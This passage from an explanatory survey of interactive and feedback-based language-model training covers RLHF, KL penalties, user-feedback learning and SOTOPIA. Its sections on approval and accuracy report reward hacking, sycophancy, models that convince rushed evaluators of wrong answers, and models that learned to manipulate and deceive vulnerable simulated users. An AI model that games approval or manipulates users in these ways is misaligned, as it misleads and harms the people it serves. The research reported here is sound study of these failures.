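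With ordinary reward training, the German improved by 11.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the English fell by 10.2 points from a starting score of 29.4. The English messages began to include repeated full stops and invented words such as "cfighting".

In seeded iterated learning, each round starts with a model called the student. The researchers copy it and train the copy, called the teacher, on reward for a short time. The teacher then writes a new set of messages, and the student imitates them for a limited number of steps. The improved student starts the next round. A student with little time to learn should pick up the teacher's regular habits more easily than its oddities. Some evidence supports this, since a separate language model usually assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

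The method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and returned to ordinary reward training, the English began to deteriorate at once. Mixing in enough human examples could protect the English even better, but the German score then rose by 3.6 points less. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, reported that training with mixed-in human examples could collapse late on, and that seeded iterated learning fit human-written text less well. The group combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

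### Anchoring a model to its starting point

The KL penalty has become a common way to limit drift, and its effect can be worked out exactly. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a response y in some situation, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of π from π₀, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

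To find the best π, define a new set of probabilities

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the first line cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as an application of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief about what to say and the reward as the evidence that revises it.

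In a version of the earlier meeting room example with slightly different numbers, the assistant gives Sam the room number alone with probability 0.70, and the room number and the new time with probability 0.29. With probability 0.01, it produces a garbled string, "room room two two". A simulated Sam gives the first reply a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. Because of a flaw in the simulation, the garbled string gets a reward of 3.

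At β = 1, the three replies have weights of 0.70, 0.29 × e ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20. Dividing each by their total of 1.69 gives the new probabilities. The table also shows a stronger and a weaker anchor.

| Reply | Reward | Start | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room number only | 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Room number and new time | 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
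| "Room room two two" | 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

If one response scores 3 points higher than another, training with anchor strength β multiplies its relative odds by exp(3/β), which is about 1.8 at β = 5, 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5. The model barely learns when the anchor is strong, so its reply will probably still leave Sam late, and it mostly produces nonsense when the anchor is weak. The intermediate setting makes the helpful reply the most likely of the three, but it also makes the garbled one 12 times as likely as before.

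No value of β can fix the flawed reward, because the penalty depends only on how probable a response was at the start. If the third reply had been unusually thoughtful and deserved its 3 points, the numbers would be identical, and the weak anchor would be the best choice. A KL penalty is better at preventing broken grammar than at preventing two agents from giving a private meaning to ordinary sentences like "Mike has a hat", which were already probable.

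### Behaviour that never comes up

The formula describes the best possible result, but training has to find it by trying responses. A reply with a probability of 0.01 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. If success takes three such moves in a row, the chance per attempt is one in a million, and 10,000 attempts will most likely produce no example to reward. Even with a perfect search, a reward of 3 at β = 1 could raise that probability to no more than about one in 50,000. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero.

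The strongest practical reason to begin with a pretrained model is that it already produces some of the behavior we want to reward. A model trained on millions of conversations will sometimes produce a polite question about what its partner knows, and a reward can make such questions more frequent. An agent that starts from random symbols has almost no chance of producing one.

Where pretraining isn't enough, supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples can make the behaviour likely enough for reward training to reinforce. Suppose the third reply to Sam is the best one, and imitation raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.10 at the expense of the short reply. With this new model as the anchor, reward training at β = 1 raises the third reply to 0.59. That matches the earlier result with β = 0.5, but without loosening the constraint on everything else the model says. Researchers have since used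 this kind of warm start for models that bargain over prices, and they have seen copying and collapse in models that learn from hidden-role games.

### Why imitation forgets more

Imitation has a drawback too, because training on new examples can erase older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies imitated worked answers, and others received a reward of 1 for each correct answer of their own. They then tested the copies on unrelated material such as general knowledge and programming. Among copies equally skilled at the new task, those trained by reward had lost much less of their older ability, even though this experiment used no KL penalty.

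A smaller experiment suggests why. A network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network initially outputs "4" 60 per cent of the time, "8" 20 per cent and odd digits the rest. If reward training only removes the wrong answers, the network ends up with "4" at 75 per cent and "8" at 25, the same proportion as before. Imitation might instead train it to output "0" for every even digit, which is just as correct but much further from its original behaviour.

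How far a model had moved on the new task, measured by KL divergence, predicted how much it forgot, accounting for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71 per cent with the language models. Forgetting depended on where the training examples came from. Imitating only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning, whereas a method that learned from other models' wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as plain imitation. When Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the correct digit labels that required the least change and trained the network to imitate them, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

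The picture game, in which reward training ruined a speaker's English, probably turned out differently because the listener was learning too. The correct answer to a chemistry question stays the same throughout training, but a listener that learns alongside the speaker can come to accept almost anything. Many small updates may then take the speaker far from where it started. A fixed listener should help, and it did for the speaker with the KL penalty. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained that speaker with a listener that had learned from human captions and no longer changed, its success with people rose from 69 to 75 per cent.

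*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to learn from expert examples while training a model on its own outputs. The student model sees only a question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with an expert's answer added to its prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model learned from medical answers that didn't include the reasoning behind them. Its accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent with ordinary imitation but rose to 43.7 per cent with the new method. When another model learned three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones, which ordinary imitation largely erased.

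The method takes about four times as long as imitation and needs a model that can make good use of an example in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with imitation, while a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 percentage points better. The method also did not easily produce large changes, such as getting a model to reason step by step when it had not done so before. Ordinary imitation may therefore still be needed for behaviour far from what the model already does.

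*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related method in which the teacher sees feedback, such as a program's error message, instead of an expert's answer. On a programming task, this method achieved a better balance between new skill and forgetting than a standard reward method. A listener's confused reply might serve the same purpose, but none of these language-model experiments included a conversation partner. They support a short phase of imitation followed by training on the model's own outputs, but they don't show whether social skills are as easy to preserve as general knowledge.

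### Small models with a teacher

Large models are trained on so much text that it is hard to see what interaction adds. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition for models trained on at most 100 million words, makes this easier to see. In 2025 it added a track for models that learn partly from interaction. Its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), describes two example systems. One received rewards for communicating successfully. The other, a small GPT-2 model, completed unfinished passages over 20 rounds, and a teacher model corrected its completions. After each round, it was trained to predict the corrected text, then to prefer the teacher's completion to its own.

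*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that entries in the interaction track outperformed the best methods of earlier years. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a small model wrote stories and a teacher model rated them for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this interactive learning improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary next-word prediction. But the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned from vastly more text than any child hears. Its ratings passed on some of the benefit of that text, so the result doesn't show that interaction can replace learning from text.

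Feedback also seemed to help more than good examples. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) tried to teach a small model to give replies that follow from what its partner has just said. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's replies helped only to a limited extent. The model improved more when it learned to prefer better replies to worse ones, particularly with a method that also kept it close to the teacher's examples. This is similar to how a KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point.

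Deciding what makes a reply better is harder. The *BabyLM Challenge Poster* describes a model of conversations between children and their caregivers, with four candidate rewards for a successful turn, none of which uses a real listener's reaction: word overlap, similarity of meaning, a quality score from a language model, and a measure of how confidently a language model processes the child's reply.

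## Learning from human feedback

Most chat systems now learn partly from people's judgments of which of two replies is better. OpenAI developed the usual procedure in two studies. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to the much more varied requests of OpenAI's customers. This produced InstructGPT, which Sap and colleagues compared with GPT-3.

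### From comparisons to a reward

Training starts from a pretrained model that has learned to imitate good answers written by people. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a hired labeler ranks them. For InstructGPT, each ranking covered four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply, so the researchers fit a second model to predict what the labelers would choose. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The gap between two answers' numbers gives the predicted preference:

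P(A preferred to B) = σ(rA − rB), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point higher, it gives 1 / 1.37, or 73 per cent, because exp(−1) is about 0.37. A gap of 2 points gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95.

Training fits the scores by penalising the reward model −log P for each choice, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler picked. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeler picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. If 73 labelers in 100 pick A, the average penalty is lowest when the gap is about 1. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 10 points to every score changes none of the predictions.

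The gap between the scores of A and B therefore measures how reliably people choose A, which can differ from how much better A is. If everyone thinks A is very slightly better, the gap will be large. If A would save one reader in four from a serious mistake and the other three mildly prefer B, B will score about 1.1 points higher.

In the last step, reinforcement learning raises the average score of the model's answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. This step can turn a slight preference among labelers into a strong one in the model. Suppose labelers choose the more flattering of two replies 55 per cent of the time, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. If the penalty's strength, β, is 1, the optimal policy gives the flattering reply 55 per cent of the time. That share rises to 88 per cent at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.05.

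People preferred the output of models trained on human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues used about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Labelers preferred its summaries of posts to those by the people who wrote the posts 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Labelers also preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

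Part of the gain with summaries came from length. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers tended to like longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. Adjusting for length reduced the preference for a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model from 70 to 65 per cent.

Stiennon and colleagues also varied how hard they trained against the reward model. With more training, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until people liked the higher-scoring summaries less. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, an over-trained model wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model had learned from a narrow range of summaries, so its scores were unreliable for anything far outside that range.

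### Rating one reply at a time

About 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what each customer wanted. OpenAI told them to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, though a considerate assistant would ask a question in those cases. Similarly, a labeler who saw Sam's question about the meeting room without the background would have no reason to prefer the reply that mentions the new time.

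Each training episode also ended after a single reply, so nothing that happened later could affect the reward. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A model that guesses will satisfy the user half the time, for an average rating of 0.5. A model that asks which meaning is right might get only 0.3 for that turn, because it hasn't answered the request yet, and then satisfy the user 90 per cent of the time. A model trained on ratings of single replies will therefore learn to guess, even though asking satisfies the user far more often.

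Slower effects are even harder to rate. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labelers to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the answers. A labeler comparing two encouraging replies about a business plan can't tell whether weeks of such replies would lead the user to put their savings into it. Developers could reward whole conversations or their outcomes instead, but each judgment would take longer to collect, and developers would find it harder to identify which reply was responsible for the result.

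### Comments instead of rankings

A comparison shows which answer a person preferred but not why. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried to use the reasons as well. InstructGPT wrote a summary, the researchers wrote a comment on what was wrong with it, and the model produced 20 revisions. A program chose the revision closest in meaning to the comment, since comments often describe what a better text would contain. GPT-3 then learned to imitate the chosen revisions.

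After training on only 100 comments, the model wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model that imitated the unrevised summaries. This difference is uncertain because the test covered just 100 posts, with error margins of about 5 points. The evidence that the model used the comments is stronger. Its chosen revisions addressed at least one of the researchers' points 72 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it revised without seeing the comment.

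This method depends heavily on pretraining, because a model has to understand a comment to learn from it. On a simple test of deleting specified words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and the next largest only 8.7 per cent.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a way to learn from comments without turning them into scores. The model learns to write the kind of answer that would receive a given comment. Developers then prompt it with the praise they want its answer to earn, collect new comments on what it writes, and train it again. To do this well, a model has to learn which answers provoke which reactions, which is closer to anticipating a listener's response than to learning to raise a score.

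### Learning from users' own replies

Users often comment on a model's replies without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27 per cent of the messages, users retried an earlier request and gave some indication of what had been wrong or missing. After the fifth turn, the share was 83 per cent. Only 1.25 per cent of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. These figures are approximate, because models are poor at this kind of sorting. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, against their own labels and found that it detected 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback.

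The user knows what the request meant, unlike a labeler. Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsatisfactory replies using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the original replies. They also gave it a summary of each user's tastes. Ten people preferred the trained model to the original model 73 per cent of the time.

In a larger automated comparison, the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original replies rose from 32.5 to 52.0 per cent. But most of this gain didn't depend on users' feedback, since a version that generated new replies without it reached 46.3 per cent. The users' messages also needed a lot of cleaning. The researchers' main measure rose by 23.4 points when they used a conventional reward model to discard bad examples, but by only 2.5 without this filter.

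Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from the user's next message without a reward model. Their method extends the self-distillation described in the previous section. The model rereads its own reply after seeing what the user said next, and for each token of the reply, training uses the quantity

log [P(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(token, given the conversation)]

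Training adjusts the probability of each token in a reply according to whether the model finds it more or less likely after seeing the user's next message. Suppose the assistant tells Sam which room a meeting is in, and Sam writes from the room at three o'clock to say that everyone is leaving. When the assistant first replied, it had an 80 per cent chance of stopping after the room number. With Sam's later message in its prompt, that chance falls to 20 per cent. The logarithm of 0.2 / 0.8 is about −1.4, and because this is negative, training makes the short reply less likely. The method works only if Sam writes back and the model can already infer from that message what it should have said.

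The researchers trained several models on 14,000 real conversations. ChatGPT models had written the replies, so the models being trained were learning from reactions to another model's behaviour. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of general answers, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, though it lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and programming problems. None of the benchmarks tested reasoning about people.

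Liu and colleagues found that learning from users' complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They had a stronger model revise failed replies using the user's complaint, and also had it answer the original question from scratch. A reward model that wasn't given the complaint preferred the revision to the new answer only 19 per cent of the time. When it was given the complaint, the two were about even. One possible reason is that many complaints add a request that nobody could have guessed from the original question.

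Praise can be even more misleading. In the experiments in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small Qwen3 model worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. A separate model judged success from the user's reaction. When shoppers gave up politely, one version of this judge counted their remarks as approval, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night of training.

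A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five runs with this judge performed similarly to a model trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, performance had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work. The lessons were still accurate, but there were few of them.

In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the model had actually done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Sam's thanks for the room number were equally sincere and uninformative. Interpreting a user's reaction better can't supply information the user doesn't have.

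### Learning to use a teacher

All of these methods change the model after a conversation has ended. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, wanted a model to make better use of feedback during a conversation. They took the term "social meta-learning" from developmental psychology, where it means learning how to learn from other people. They also cite earlier evidence that standard post-training can weaken a model's ability to use feedback.

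In one set-up, a student model tries to solve a competition mathematics problem, and a teacher model that has the correct answer comments on each attempt. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a correct solution within four turns and 0 otherwise. Because the reward covers the whole conversation, an early turn that doesn't solve the problem can still be rewarded if it leads to a useful comment. The teacher can be another copy of the student, and using a stronger teacher in training made little difference.

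After training on 2,000 problems, Gemma 3 12B continued to benefit from comments for up to ten turns. A version trained with the same reinforcement learning, but on single answers, did about as well on the first attempt but fell further behind as the conversation went on. Training on mathematics also helped the model use comments on its programming, and vice versa.

Cook and colleagues then tested the models on easier mathematics problems, presented either whole or in pieces over several turns. None of the training problems had been split into pieces.

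| Training | Complete problems solved | Problems in pieces solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Gemma model | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Reward for single answers | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| Reward for whole conversations | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Training on single answers was slightly better for complete problems but made almost no difference when the information arrived gradually. Training on conversations recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by splitting up the problems.

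The student model rarely asked questions at the start, and the reward alone was slow to teach it to. Cook and colleagues therefore added a phase of imitation, the warm start described in the previous section. In some of the example conversations, they replaced wrong attempts with useful questions. The student model had written these questions with the correct answer in its prompt. After this phase and further reward training, the model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask a clarifying question when a problem came in pieces, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

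A student that asks good questions must detect that it lacks some information and that its partner may have it. That is part of social reasoning, but it was fairly easy here because the teacher always knew the answer and wanted to help. In Sam's case, the assistant was the one with the information, and it needed to recognise that Sam didn't have it.

### What feedback teaches about other minds

A model trained on human ratings could learn that people like polite, well-organised answers without learning anything about what those people believe. But it is reasonable to expect the model to learn more. People tend to dislike replies that answer the wrong question or omit what they need, so a model that anticipates what its listener knows and wants should get better ratings.

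*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests that human feedback may indirectly make replies fit the cooperative principles of conversation, such as giving as much information as the listener needs. It also cites a mathematical argument that treats a language model as a speaker with limited ability to work out how to communicate well. In this argument, training with human feedback approximates a speaker who weighs possible replies by how well they would serve a listener. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has this form, but the reward model takes the listener's place, and it represents the labelers' average taste and has no access to Sam's beliefs.

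A reward model can still learn some facts about people. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them, so that the person who did something became the one it was done to. Their larger reward model preferred the original 97 per cent of the time. Errors about who did what can therefore lower a reward, at least when a reader can check them against the text.

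The best-known evidence that feedback helps with theory of mind comes from Max van Duijn and colleagues (2023), who compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10. Instruction-tuned models from the GPT family often did better than the children, while base models mostly failed. Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning had rewarded cooperative communication, which takes the other person and the context into account.

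However, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* points out that the tuned and base models mostly came from different families. Only Falcon appeared in both forms, so differences in size or design could explain the other results. Instruction tuning also often trains models to imitate written answers. A model may fail a test simply because it hasn't been trained to answer questions.

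Closer comparisons have been less encouraging. InstructGPT did about as well as GPT-3 on Sap and colleagues' social questions, and instruction tuning made no reliable difference in Trott and colleagues' study. The chat versions of Llama-2 were slightly worse at predicting moves in Rock, Paper, Scissors but slightly better at playing. Riemer and colleagues find this unsurprising, because such tuning shifts a model from predicting what comes next towards choosing what to do. Even so, a simple program that counted the opponent's past moves played far better than any of the language models.

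These results fit the idea that feedback does more to help models use what they have already learned about people than to teach them anything new. The evidence is weak, though, since most of it comes from small or old models and none of the studies varied only the human ratings. A stronger test would train some copies of one base model on ratings from people who had to act on its replies, and other copies on ratings from people who only read them.

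*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a more direct way to teach a model about its listener. Before replying, the assistant drafts a message and predicts how the user would respond, for example with a correction or a request for clarification. It can then revise the draft and predict again. For the draft it sends, training compares the prediction with the user's actual response. No real user responds to the discarded drafts, so after the conversation the researchers ask a simulated user how it would have replied to each one. From a rating, the assistant would learn only that the user was unhappy, whereas this method would train it to predict what the user will do. The method can only be as accurate as the simulated user, which has to respond to each draft as the real user would have.

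### When approval and accuracy diverge

The main objection to learning from approval is that people can reward only what seems good to them. A model can earn a high rating by being right, but also by agreeing with the user or by making a wrong answer look convincing. The tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and looked for its source in the data used to train such systems. People were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training can amplify this tendency even if it appears in only a minority of comparisons, as the earlier calculation shows.

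Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary feedback training makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18.3 points for programming problems. The researchers hadn't tried to make the model deceptive. Its evaluators had too little time to check the answers, so convincing them was an easier way to get a reward than solving the problem.

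Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well towards everyone else. The feedback did teach the models to adapt to their listeners, as van Duijn and colleagues' hypothesis would predict, but the models used this ability to obtain approval at the listeners' expense. The users were simulated and the experiment was designed to reveal such effects, so it doesn't show how often they occur in real products.

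A milder failure occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

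Automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release because of the users' reactions. The same kind of approval had helped to cause the sycophancy, and now it helped to hide it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

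OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account can't show how much the buttons contributed. The account is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found in conversations from public websites. The requests that led users to praise a model were slightly more toxic than average, and users sometimes praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

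After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings looked good. Its account doesn't measure the effect of these changes. The changes would make a sycophantic model easier to catch, but they don't alter what the ratings reward.

A more direct remedy is to penalise sycophancy in the reward. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses to typical conversations for sycophancy and used the scores in training. It reported that the share of sycophantic replies in its tests fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6. The reduction is substantial, but the test was OpenAI's own and measured much the same thing as the training reward. A model could also score well on individual replies and still give in gradually over a long conversation.

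Williams and colleagues tried two other remedies, training their models further on examples of safe behaviour and using a judge model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. Both helped in some situations but backfired in others, where some models learned subtler forms of manipulation. Filtering removed the manipulation the judge could recognise, but the model still earned reward for winning the user's approval in the remaining conversations.

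## Simulated conversations scored by a language model

Ratings of single replies can't reward a question for helping three turns later, and people are too slow and expensive to rate thousands of whole conversations. A cheaper option is to have language models hold the conversations and another language model, the judge, score them. This implements the part of Sap and colleagues' proposal that uses proxies for human behaviour. Much of this work uses a single environment, SOTOPIA.

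### An episode of SOTOPIA

For *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 90 scenarios and 40 characters, which they checked by hand. Each character has an occupation, a personality, values, a way of making decisions and a secret. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and a woman is interested. Both characters know this, but neither knows the other's goal. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90.

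What else the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's full profile except for the secret. Acquaintances see a name, an occupation and some public information, and strangers see nothing. The characters then take turns. At each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical such as playing music, do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns.

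The judge reads the whole episode and scores each character on seven dimensions. To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zhou and colleagues had people rate 200 episodes with the same instructions. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores for characters played by models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion.

| Dimension | Scale | What the judge looks for | Correlation with people |
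|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0.71 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Secrets the character gave away | 0.22 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Norms or laws the character broke | 0.33 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | 0.56 |
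| Finances | −5 to 5 | Material gains and losses | 0.62 |

The overall score is the average of all seven scores, so it can't exceed 40/7, or about 5.7. GPT-4 was fairly good at judging whether a character got what it wanted, but poor at judging whether it kept a secret. When GPT-4's scores differed from people's, they were more often higher than lower. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, so no judge could have matched them all.

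On the 20 hardest tasks, people scored 5.95 for goal completion when they talked to GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored 4.85 when it talked to people. GPT-4 made some basic mistakes. As a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, which left it no room to bargain without exceeding its target. A person in the same position opened at $400. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. GPT-4 is now an old model, but most attempts to train models in SOTOPIA have started from much smaller ones.

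### Imitating the conversations that scored well

Learning from a simulated society slightly predates SOTOPIA. In Stable Alignment, which Ruibo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, language-model agents answered questions about social issues, received criticism from simulated peers and revised their answers. The method was meant to teach values, and the agents had no private goals. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, describes the training as imitation, then self-criticism, then "realignment", with data taken from the simulated discussions. GPT models were already rating the answers, according to *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), but the trained model still answered in a single turn.

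Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, moved to multi-turn conversations. They had GPT-4 write 100 new social tasks for each round of training and ran ten conversations per task. First, two copies of GPT-4 played the characters, and GPT-4 scored the conversations for goal completion. A small model, Mistral-7B, learned to imitate those that scored well. Mistral-7B then played both characters and learned to imitate its own best conversations.

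Learning from GPT-4 helped the small model more than learning from itself, and learning from both helped most. Across all 90 SOTOPIA scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the partner and GPT-4 as the judge, the small model's goal score rose from 5.07 to 7.62, the same as GPT-4's. Human raters, who judged only the 14 hardest scenarios, rated the trained model about 2 points higher on both believability and maintaining relationships.

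Wang, Yu and colleagues report that the model lost some of its older skills when it learned only from its own conversations. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 49.2 to 43.5 per cent. The score fell to 47.5 per cent when the model imitated only GPT-4, and to 48.6 per cent when it imitated GPT-4 and then itself.

This method treats every turn in a good conversation as good, so if the buyer rambles for six turns and then makes a clever offer, the model learns both the rambling and the offer.

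### Working out which utterance helped

Deciding which utterances in a long interaction earned the final result is called credit assignment. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o reread each finished conversation and give every utterance a share, A, between 0 and 1, according to how much it had contributed. The reward for the utterance is

r = G × A

where G is the score for the whole episode. In a conversation that scored 8 out of 10, an offer with a share of 1 earns 8 and an idle remark with a share of 0 earns nothing. If the partner was impossible and the episode scored 2, an equally good offer earns at most 2.

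They did this separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, then rescaled the results and averaged them. They trained a second model to predict these rewards from the conversation so far, because its ending isn't known yet during training. Finally, they trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning, one utterance at a time.

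The comparisons below are for the hard scenarios. GPT-4o was the judge, and the partner was a model trained only by imitation.

| How Qwen2.5-7B learned | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the full episode score | 5.61 |
| Separate shares, goal only | 7.21 |
| Separate shares, relationship only | 7.24 |
| Separate shares, goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

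Training with equal credit for every utterance gave worse results than stopping after imitation. Hindsight also mattered a great deal, because the value of asking the seller why he wants to get rid of the chair, for example, depends on his answer. When GPT-4o scored each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation, the trained model reached only 6.69.

Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal. Yu and colleagues suggest that getting on well with someone makes the conversation flow better. The judge may also give higher goal scores to friendly conversations, whatever the characters achieved.

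With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios and GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. On the full set, the trained model scored 8.31, ahead of GPT-4o but slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model trained with another method.

### Dividing credit with Shapley values

GPT-4o assigns each utterance's share by impression. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, with the utterances as the players. The method deletes some utterances from a conversation, along with the partner's replies to them, lets two models continue from what remains, and has a judge score the outcome.

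Suppose the buyer of the antique chair compliments the seller on how well they have looked after it, then offers $80 in cash and says she can take it away today. Conversations that continue from neither utterance score 4 on average. Those that continue from only the compliment score 5, from only the offer 6, and from both 9.

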